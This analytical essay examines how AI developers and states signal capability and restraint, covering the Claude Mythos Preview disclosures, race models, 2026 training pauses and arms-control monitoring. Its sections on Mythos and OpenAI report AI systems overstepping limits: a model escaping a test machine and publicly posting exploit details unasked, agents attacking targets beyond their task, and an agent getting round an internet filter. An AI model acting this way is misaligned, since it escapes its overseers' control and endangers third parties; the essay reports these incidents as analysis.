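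A training method has no countermeasure in this sense. Nearly all the harm from revealing one is that rivals will use it, and the developer can't take it back. Withholding the method makes sense unless rivals are likely to discover it soon on their own. The developer can still publish what the method achieved.

A benchmark score, a model's result on a standard set of tasks, comes closest to what Holmes recommends. It describes an ability but reveals almost nothing about the mechanism. Rivals can't make the score worse, though they learn what is possible and how far behind they are.

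Outsiders may not believe a score, because a model can do well if the answers were in its training data, and a developer can report its best run out of many. Carlini and colleagues met the first problem when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, and it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore preferred to test it on previously unknown flaws, which it couldn't have memorised. A developer with a weak model could hire human experts to find a few such flaws and credit the model with them, but faking thousands would be expensive. By Spence's reasoning, a large number of new flaws is therefore a good signal, though publishing them is far more dangerous than publishing a score.

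### What Anthropic revealed about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model and a programme for using it defensively, described in *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). It claimed that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage.

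The company worried less about the model finding flaws than about it exploiting them by writing code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about the model's ability to combine such pieces into a complete attack, and that this was a primary reason for the limited release.

Anthropic also published a system card, a long document describing how it had tested the model and what it had found. It is unusual for a developer to write one for a model that it isn't putting on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives three main cybersecurity results:

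- On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the model solved all 35 that Anthropic used, in every one of ten attempts. Anthropic itself considers the benchmark too easy to be informative any longer.
- On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws from a description, it scored 83%, against 67% for the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.
- In 250 attempts to exploit crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser, it far outperformed Opus 4.6, but nearly every success relied on the same two bugs.

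The Firefox test shows how a result can be overstated when people repeat it without the details. Carlini and colleagues reported 181 working exploits. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described these as 181 "usable attacks" built on flaws that Mythos had found. But Opus 4.6 had found the crashes, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that would normally contain an attack. Anthropic disclosed both facts, though readers had to look for them.

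Some of what the card discloses is unflattering. Outside testers found that the model could not complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment or find any new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. An earlier version, told to escape from a test computer and send a message to a researcher, did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites. A company that wanted only to reassure customers would probably have left that out. But disclosing the episode is not entirely against the company's interest, because it also advertises how capable the model is.

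Anthropic withheld the model's weights, the details of unrepaired flaws and nearly everything about training, which the card describes as using a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data. It disclosed much more about its search procedure. Carlini and colleagues explain that they placed a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it experiment. They directed different copies to different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs, and had a final copy check each report. A competitor could reproduce this procedure in days but would not get the same results without the weights, so Anthropic could reveal it without giving away the valuable part of the mechanism.

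The card also notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous models, did not require the restriction. This makes the restriction harder to interpret, because observers learn from a voluntary restriction only that the company preferred it, for whatever mix of reasons. They would learn more if a company withheld a model for crossing a published threshold, since they would then know that the company believes the model crossed that threshold.

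### Could outsiders check the claim?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it on a simulated corporate network where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

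These tests independently support the general claim that the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. They don't address the claim that it had found flaws in every major operating system and browser, which outsiders could judge only from the flaws themselves.

In April, specialists could examine only a few of the flaws the model had found. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and several in Linux that together gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Maintainers had already repaired all of these, so specialists could read the code and confirm that the flaws had existed. These three examples show that the model could find serious flaws, but not how many it had found.

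Later evidence on the number of flaws found is good on some points and thin on others. Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had repaired 629. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anyone can look up the published entries, which concern widely used software such as Linux, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL, and often have an identifier from an independent body.

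Anthropic's models found thousands of real flaws, but the dashboard doesn't separate Mythos Preview's findings from those of the other models. Anthropic engaged the firms that checked the findings, and 3,225 of the reported findings went to maintainers without that check. The dashboard also covers only open-source projects, so readers can't use it to confirm what Mythos Preview found in closed products such as Windows.

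The severity of the flaws is less certain than their number. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, and that if this held for the rest, there would be over a thousand additional critical flaws. But the team sent reviewers the most severe-looking findings first, so the 198 may not be typical. Many of the flaws published since then are rated medium or low, but this sample may underrepresent severe flaws, because simple flaws are quicker to repair and so reach the public list sooner.

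Anthropic released hashes of documents about unpublished flaws. A hash is a short code that serves as a cryptographic commitment, because once it is public, the document's owner can't change the hidden document unnoticed. The post by Carlini and colleagues listed 15 hashes for flaws and exploits it mentioned, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In July the post still showed the hashes without the documents. This may not have broken the promise, because the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the post was 20 August.

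Until Anthropic publishes the documents, the hashes prove little. The researchers pointed out that the hidden files could be empty. But publishing the hashes let the company put its reputation at stake, since everyone would later see if a document was missing or trivial.

Anthropic has since applied the idea on a much larger scale, with a ledger of 7,349 hashes. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how a reader can recompute a hash once the company publishes the report behind it. Anthropic adds that some totals fell between October and November, after it found that it had counted many flaws more than once. The ledger uses a longer type of hash than the April post, so a reader can't match the post's 15 hashes to ledger entries without the original documents.

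### The charge of marketing

Many critics suspected that the announcement was mainly publicity. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, criticizes the 244-page system card for omitting the number of new vulnerabilities, a list of them and the false-positive rate. The claim of "thousands" appeared in the accompanying announcements. The criticism was fair in April, because Anthropic was asking readers to accept a striking number on its word when it could have published the total and the error rate without helping an attacker. The dashboard now gives both figures, which is some evidence that security was not the reason for leaving them out.

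Restricting the release was not in itself good evidence that the model was dangerous. A company gives up more revenue by withholding a strong model than a weak one, whereas Spence's condition requires the signal to cost less for the company with the strong model. A developer with an ordinary product could withhold it at little cost and still get publicity. The restriction is better evidence of intention than of capability. If observers already accept from AISI's tests that the model is strong, they can infer that Anthropic gave up real sales to keep it from attackers. That inference is weaker because the company also gained publicity and close relations with some of the largest software companies.

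People outside Anthropic had noticed a change before the announcement. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who said that AI-generated bug reports had been obviously poor for months and then suddenly became good. He was describing AI tools in general, so his remark makes Anthropic's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm anything about Mythos.

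The restriction loosened within six months. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic introduced three access tiers for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models, including the newer Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards blocking their work.

### GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had done something similar seven years earlier, in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Some researchers praised the caution, while others called it a stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages from May and the full one in November, and the feared harms had not appeared by then.

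The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted by The Decoder, thought the staged release achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a useful precedent. In Green and Long's terms, GPT-2 was not unique enough to be worth hiding. The lack of harm doesn't show who was right about the danger, since the model might have been harmless all along or the delay might have given people time to prepare. OpenAI feared what people might do with the model's text, which nobody could test before release. Outsiders could check much more of Anthropic's claim because its fears concerned flaws that already existed in real software.

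Anthropic did not expect to keep its lead for long either, so it wanted defenders to start repairs at once. By November, maintainers had repaired about 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them. Some of those reports were recent, but the head start had not yet given maintainers enough time to repair most of the flaws.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). More people can benefit from the model than if OpenAI had withheld it entirely, but an ordinary customer can't tell from a refusal whether the model has exceptional hacking abilities. AISI could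 tell because it tested an early version with the cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs.

### What competitors do with the information

The drawback of disclosure discussed so far is that others can copy a capability or defend against it. Competitors may also take more or fewer risks when they learn of a rival's strength.

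*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

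With two teams, the equilibrium depends as follows on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose s = μ/(2e).
- If each knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/(1 + e).
- If both know both capabilities, the stronger team chooses s = g/e, where g is its lead.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety. The third rule comes from the weaker team's incentive to overtake the leader. If the leader chooses safety s, the weaker team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − g. Winning this way would be worth about s − g to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader therefore raises its safety only until these values are equal, at s = g/e. If its lead is small, it can choose very little safety without giving the weaker team a reason to overtake.

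The table gives the risk of disaster that follows from these rules, averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have.

| Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information increases the danger. The largest increase in the table comes when teams learn their own capability, because a team that discovers it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. But no disclosure policy can stop a real developer from testing its own models, so the developer decides only whether to share the results with its rival. Sharing them moves both teams from the fourth column to the fifth, which raises the average risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the third,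 where capability varies less and a team minds less if its rival wins.

In some races, the effects are much larger than the averages. In the first row, suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.95 and the risk is 5%. If they learn that their capabilities are nearly equal, the stronger team's safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If the capabilities are instead 1.0 and 0.1, learning each other's capability lowers the risk from 50% to 10%, because the stronger team discovers that it can be careful without losing.

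Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied the same three states of knowledge in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, too, competitors trade safety against performance and a disaster hurts everyone, but the better performer doesn't always win. They varied how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory, and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. Competitors who discover they are far apart compete less hard, while those who discover they are close cut more corners.

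Whether an announcement like Anthropic's makes a race safer therefore depends on how close the rivals are, which the company may not know, and on how much they exaggerate their progress. If a developer that is far behind persuades the leader that it has nearly caught up, the leader will take the risks of a close race without being in one. Independent tests such as AISI's reduce that danger, but they will also reveal a close race when there is one.

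The calculation above holds both teams' capabilities fixed, so learning about a rival doesn't help a team improve. Real disclosures can, depending on what the developer reveals. Suppose the leader, with a capability of 1.0, publishes its training method as well as its score, and the weaker team uses the method to go from 0.1 to 0.8. The gap shrinks to 0.2, and the risk is 80% rather than the 10% it would have been if the leader had revealed only its score. In this model, a developer that is well ahead makes the race safer by showing what its system can do, as long as it doesn't also show its rivals how to catch up.

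## Showing that one intends restraint

A rival can know how far ahead a developer is without knowing what the developer will do with its lead. Testing the developer's models can't settle that, so outsiders have to go by what the developer says, what it has done before and what it would lose by changing its mind.

An honest statement of intent can go out of date. A model's abilities stay the same if nobody alters its weights, but a company's intentions can change if it replaces its chief executive, runs short of money or finds a competitor catching up, and a government's can change if it loses an election. A sender promising restraint therefore has to convince observers that it intends restraint now and will still intend it when restraint becomes harder to maintain.

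### Four ways to pay for a promise

Spence's applicants paid for their education before an employer hired them. A sender can also arrange to bear the cost of a signal later, or only if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costly signals into four kinds by when the sender bears the cost and whether the amount depends on the sender's later actions. The political scientist James Fearon described two of these, sunk costs and tied hands, in 1997, and Quek added the other two. The AI examples in the table come from the CSET brief.

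| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing to account for the chips in a data centre |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | An investment in more interpretable models |

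A company that publicly promises to test its models ties its hands, because customers and regulators can punish it if it skips a test. The promise adds no burden if the company always meant to run the tests. Money spent on a testing centre cannot be recovered, whatever the company later does with the results. The cost of investing in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can follow, is reducible if careful use of them recovers some of the money, perhaps because engineers find faults sooner.

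Most real signals mix these kinds. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance an installment cost. Installments, unlike sunk costs, have the weakness that the sender may stop paying. Observers have to guess how long the payments will last, unless stopping would cost more than continuing.

Reducible costs are the least familiar kind. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation was a nuisance and did not help the US win a war, but it reduced what the US would lose in one, which made the threat to fight more believable.

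### Which costs people find convincing

Quek tested the four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person took part in one of four experiments and read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They also read that the threat had cost X, or would cost it, 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the reducible-cost experiment, for example, X had incurred a cost of 2 and would recover 2 if it carried out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The table gives their average ratings.

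| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than none. The ratings fell slightly, but by amounts that could easily be due to chance. This may be because, as Fearon had suggested, observers infer from a half-hearted signal that the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one. High sunk costs and tightly tied hands did make the threat more believable. With high installment costs, the rating rose from 4.00 to 4.35, but a rise at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven, so these costs may have had no effect. Quek thinks people discount future costs.

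Only reducible costs raised the ratings at both steps, and either rise would very rarely occur by chance. Quek tentatively suggests that people have a reason to believe X, however little it paid, because it can get its money back by keeping its word.

A low reducible cost made a message more believable than the same message without one, but changing the wording had a larger effect. At a cost of 0, the four messages described the same situation, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. A threat with a low reducible cost was rated 4.04, lower than a threat with the tied-hands wording and a cost of 0.

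The participants were also judging threats by imaginary countries, whereas a developer promising restraint wants people to believe it will hold back. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve. A leader who means to carry out a threat can commit himself to it without giving anything up, because voters punish leaders who back down. Voters who dislike a foreign rival have less reason to punish a leader for breaking a promise to treat it gently. Yoder cites experiments in which the penalty for breaking such promises was weaker than the penalty for backing down from threats, or absent.

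Even an honest sender may have to use signals that hurt its own interests to reassure a rival. A country that gives up weapons to calm one neighbour also becomes weaker against the others. Similarly, an AI company that slows down to reassure the public or its closest competitor loses ground to all its competitors.

The third difficulty Yoder identifies is that observers may not know which concern motivated a friendly act. A sender with hostile aims has a strong incentive to let them assume the most flattering one.

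### The delay of Claude

The CSET brief credits Anthropic with avoiding the rush that followed ChatGPT, because it held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. The brief treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and argues that bearing it made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that it had feared starting an arms race, and called the decision "very commercially expensive", as reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*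 (2026). ChatGPT's success suggests that the loss could have been large, though nobody can say how many people would have used Claude in the summer of 2022.

At the time, few people outside the company could see any of this. The public saw a company without a chatbot, and most companies without a chatbot hadn't built one. Suppose that 20 AI companies had no chatbot on sale that summer and that two of them were holding one back. An observer who knew those numbers, but not the names, would have given Anthropic a 10% chance of being one of the two, the same as a company with nothing to hold back. The sacrifice, however large, could not earn Anthropic the trust of people who didn't know about it.

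Revealing the sacrifice afterwards still gives some evidence of restraint. By March 2023 Anthropic gave up very little by saying what it had done a year earlier, but employees and investors would have known if the story was false, so inventing it would have been risky. The motive is harder to check, because a young company might also hold back a model if it was unreliable or if the company had too few chips to serve customers. Tech Newsday's report of Amodei's remarks appeared on 25 February 2026, a day after Anthropic had formally dropped a pledge to pause development. The timing may be a coincidence, but the company had reason to remind people of its past restraint.

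The delay was also the weaker kind of installment, since Anthropic could have ended it at any time by releasing the model. Even an observer who knew about Claude in 2022 would have had to guess how long the restraint would last.

Restraint can do good even if nobody sees it. If Anthropic was right that releasing Claude would start a race, withholding it delayed that race by some months. But to get credit for its restraint at the time, Anthropic would have had to show outsiders a working chatbot. Its competitors would then have learned that such a product was possible and that people liked it, which is much of what they later learned from ChatGPT. If they had only heard rumours about Claude, they might have sped up without being reassured at all.

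A developer may therefore have to reveal what it is holding back to prove that it is holding something back. Anthropic did so in April 2026 when it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model, a step that DGI's *The Deferral Trap* calls unusual. Outsiders knew there was a model to withhold only because of the card and the announcement, which also showed competitors what level of hacking ability was within reach.

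A developer can reduce this leakage by publishing only a score, or by waiting until its competitors have nearly caught up. But if it waits, it reveals its restraint when abandoning that restraint would gain it little.

### Pauses and promises in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about their restraint within weeks, so observers knew what the companies claimed to be giving up but could confirm little of it.

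After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Outsiders could confirm the reason for the pause, because Hugging Face had itself disclosed the attack. But OpenAI controls the computers used for training, so the public had to take its word that this training had stopped. When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, customers could not tell whether, or by how much, the pause had delayed it.

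Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Any outside firms that took part in the evaluations would have noticed them stop, but only Anthropic could say whether the training had paused.

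In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, covering training, evaluation and running them with tools. News reports disagreed about the cause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) linked it to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Only OpenAI could judge whether it had reached that confidence, so outsiders could not have told whether it had resumed too early.

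If these pauses happened as the companies described them, both companies were willing to stop some work when their systems got out of control. A careless company might have done the same, because lawsuits and angry customers are expensive. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of whether either company would stop for a danger that had not yet caused it public embarrassment. The August pauses were also short, and Quek's participants found a low sunk cost no more convincing than none. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed having evaluators work inside the companies, and they might at least be able to confirm the next pause.

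OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gave outsiders a little more to check. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, meaning the limits people had set on what it could do. Outsiders could see whether the model was on sale, but the test results, the planned date and the model's other abilities were known only from inside the company.

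A developer with a disappointing model would also have reason to withdraw it, and might prefer to call it unsafe. That is less likely here, because few business customers want to hear that a supplier's newest model goes beyond its instructions. The public knew about OpenAI's sacrifice at the time, unlike the delay of Claude. But the size of the sacrifice depends on how well the model would have sold, which outsiders can't judge without knowing what it can do.

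Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can compare versions and check that it removed its pause pledge. Earlier versions contained a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

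The old pledge was an attempt to tie Anthropic's hands, and such a pledge is only as strong as the penalty for abandoning it. Anthropic rewrote the pledge openly instead of breaking it, which probably reduced the penalty, though the change still drew criticism. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. But she also thought that Anthropic had always fallen short on preventing harm, so the change can't have reduced her trust much. The disappointment of customers, employees and regulators who had relied on the pledge would matter more. Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly by agreeing in advance not to change the pledge without a year's notice or an outsider's consent.

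The narrower policy may be more believable in one respect. Competitors may never have expected Anthropic to stop while they overtook it, since a promise is hard to believe if keeping it would ruin the sender. But whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends partly on its competitors' unreleased models, which outsiders can't see and Anthropic can only estimate. So although the policy is public, outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic was following it.

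### Reassuring a rival state

Governments have a harder version of this problem, because a rival that doesn't believe them may go to war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a case in which the United States seems about to develop AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Its adversaries might fear that this AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every sphere indefinitely. If they also feared that the US would use this advantage to threaten their survival, they might attack first. Patell and Guest ask how the US could convince them that it would hold back even with such an advantage. They don't claim that this is the best way to avoid war, and they note that the advantage may be impossible to gain.

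American companies are currently better placed than the US government to build such systems, but foreign governments may not distinguish between the two. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, to American state power.

In their model, the US is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The rival can start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If it waits, the US gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. If the US uses it, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive US gains V_D from using it, while a restrained one gains nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 20, V_B is 100 and V_D is 50.

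If a large enough sunk cost would persuade the rival to wait, a restrained US would accept one of up to 20, which is what it would lose in the war it avoids. An aggressive US would accept up to 70, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 50. A rising sunk cost therefore deters the restrained type before the aggressive type, which reverses the separating condition that Spence's signals require. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

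Tying hands removes the incentive to break a promise. If breaking it would lower the US's payoff by at least 50, even an aggressive US has nothing to gain by doing so. The rival can then rely on the promise even though it still can't tell which type of US it faces.

#### Why the promise may not last

Patell and Guest give two reasons why such promises are hard to believe, the first of which they call the power shift problem. A penalty that would hurt the US today may matter little once the US has overwhelming power, because other countries could no longer punish it and powerful AI might have made it far richer. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either, particularly if the US had gained by it. They expect some penalty to remain, since the US would presumably rather be admired than feared, but they doubt it would be enough on its own.

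Yoder describes a similar difficulty with China in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but American observers knew that a rising power has reason to cooperate while weak, whatever it plans to do when strong. China's cooperation was therefore poor evidence of its later intentions.

The type shift problem is that the US could sincerely intend restraint now and later change its mind. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Suppose the rival is sure that the US is restrained today, but thinks it will become aggressive with probability p by the time it has the advantage. If no penalty would then restrain the US, the rival loses 100p on average by waiting and 20 by going to war, so it waits only if p is at most 20%. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy would help,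 because each meeting gives the rival fresh evidence about what American leaders want.

#### How uncertainty helps

The calculation so far assumes that the US will certainly get the advantage. But a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the US will get it, or that it would last. Patell and Guest argue that the US then has less to prove, since it only has to keep the rival's fear below the level at which war looks worthwhile.

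Extending their inequality shows how much this matters. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the advantage is possible and, if it is, an even chance that the US will get it. The combined chance is 25%, so the rival's expected loss from waiting is 25p. It will now wait even if it thinks the US is 80% likely to become aggressive, compared with 20% before.

This creates a problem for a government that wants to prove its restraint by revealing what it is holding back. If the US showed its rival a system that clearly gave the US a decisive advantage, the 25% would become 100%. The demonstration would reduce the rival's expected loss only if it also cut the perceived chance of aggression to less than a quarter of its previous level. Patell and Guest notice a milder form of this problem in their own proposals. Stricter oversight of secret AI-derived weapons could reassure rivals,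 but it could also suggest that such weapons are on the way.

A company that wants the public's trust can benefit from revealing a model it has decided not to sell. A government with a frightened rival may do better to commit to restraint early, before it has anything alarming to reveal.

#### Making aggression impossible

Patell and Guest's strongest proposal is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make it difficult or impossible for the US to threaten a rival's survival later. The US could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for such a threat, such as designing radically new weapons, or systems that would refuse to use those abilities even if an operator ordered them to. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would no longer have to worry about who was president.

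No one can yet give such a guarantee. Users often get models to do things that developers have tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. A system that kept to its limits might still help build a successor without those limits, or contribute to general research that others used to make weapons. The rival would also have to be sure that the US had no secret system elsewhere.

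Patell and Guest also suggest a form of reducible cost, in which the US would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. For example, it could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This would work even if American voters didn't care about the promise and other governments were too weak to punish the US. But in the example the chips would have to be worth at least 50 to the US, and powerful AI might make them easier to replace while making aggression more rewarding. The US could also try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

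Patell and Guest think the US is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today, and say it is far from obvious that it should. Their more modest proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. They expect each measure to be too weak alone but hope that several together might be enough.

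#### Does reassurance concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that the US would be acting in its own interest by making concessions to its adversaries, though some people will object, especially to giving up an advantage before the US has won it. They reason that a war with a power of similar strength would do the US enormous harm even if it won, while the concessions would take away only its ability to threaten its rivals' survival. They point out that at times during the Cold War the US designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the ability to win a nuclear war.

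The reply works well for narrow promises. In the model, a restrained US loses nothing by making a promise it was going to keep anyway, and avoids a war that would lower its payoff by 20. The reply works less well for limits on what AI systems can do, because these might also hold back useful science. Patell and Guest also acknowledge that a country able to bind itself may come under pressure to do so again. A rival could first ask for an assurance of its survival and later demand that the US abandon an ally. They think it may be reasonable to promise respect for sovereignty, but leave open which demands the US should refuse.

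## Why monitoring between rivals can reveal too much

A government that doubts a rival's promise can ask to check it. Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantee, for example, would work only if America's rival could confirm that the United States had no secret system elsewhere. But inspectors who look for a forbidden system will also see the permitted ones, and the fences and guards around them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency–security trade-off is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

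The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, though rivals could in principle agree on the outcome that arming would produce and keep the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it likes. They try to explain why states refuse to do so.

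### The model

Two states, A and B, are in dispute over something they both want. B might arm, and A might monitor B. Each period goes as follows:

1. A either takes a costly action against B, such as going to war or building up its own forces, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. The costly action ends the bargaining.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
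3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to try to arm.
4. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once, because B gains by showing off its new strength. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ.

The detection probability τ is low when A has only its own spies and satellites, and higher when B lets A's inspectors in. Under a deal, A gives B better terms for as long as it detects no attempt to arm. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal without inspections is possible if and only if

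δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs B k and succeeds with probability λ. B's prospects are worth W once it is armed, but only V if A catches it and ends the deal. The gain from arming arrives a period later, so B discounts it by δ, a number between 0 and 1.

The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. S is the surplus, or how much better off the two states are in total with the deal than without it. It is the most that A can offer B as a reward while still gaining something itself. B loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, with probability λ, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, with probability τ(1 − λ).

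Suppose that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, W − V = 3 and S = 1. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.44, and the risk is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so a deal requires A to detect at least 36% of failed attempts (τ ≥ 0.36). If A's spies would detect only 20%, the risk is 0.32, which is less than the temptation, and B will cheat. If arming mattered less, so that W − V were 2, A would need to detect only 11%, and its spies would be sufficient. For the same reason, Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, under which a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power far more.

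### What inspections add

If spying isn't good enough, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. A deal of this kind has to meet two conditions. One is the inequality above, with the higher τ and with S and V adjusted for the fact that A may now punish B by attacking with the help of what its inspectors have seen. The other is

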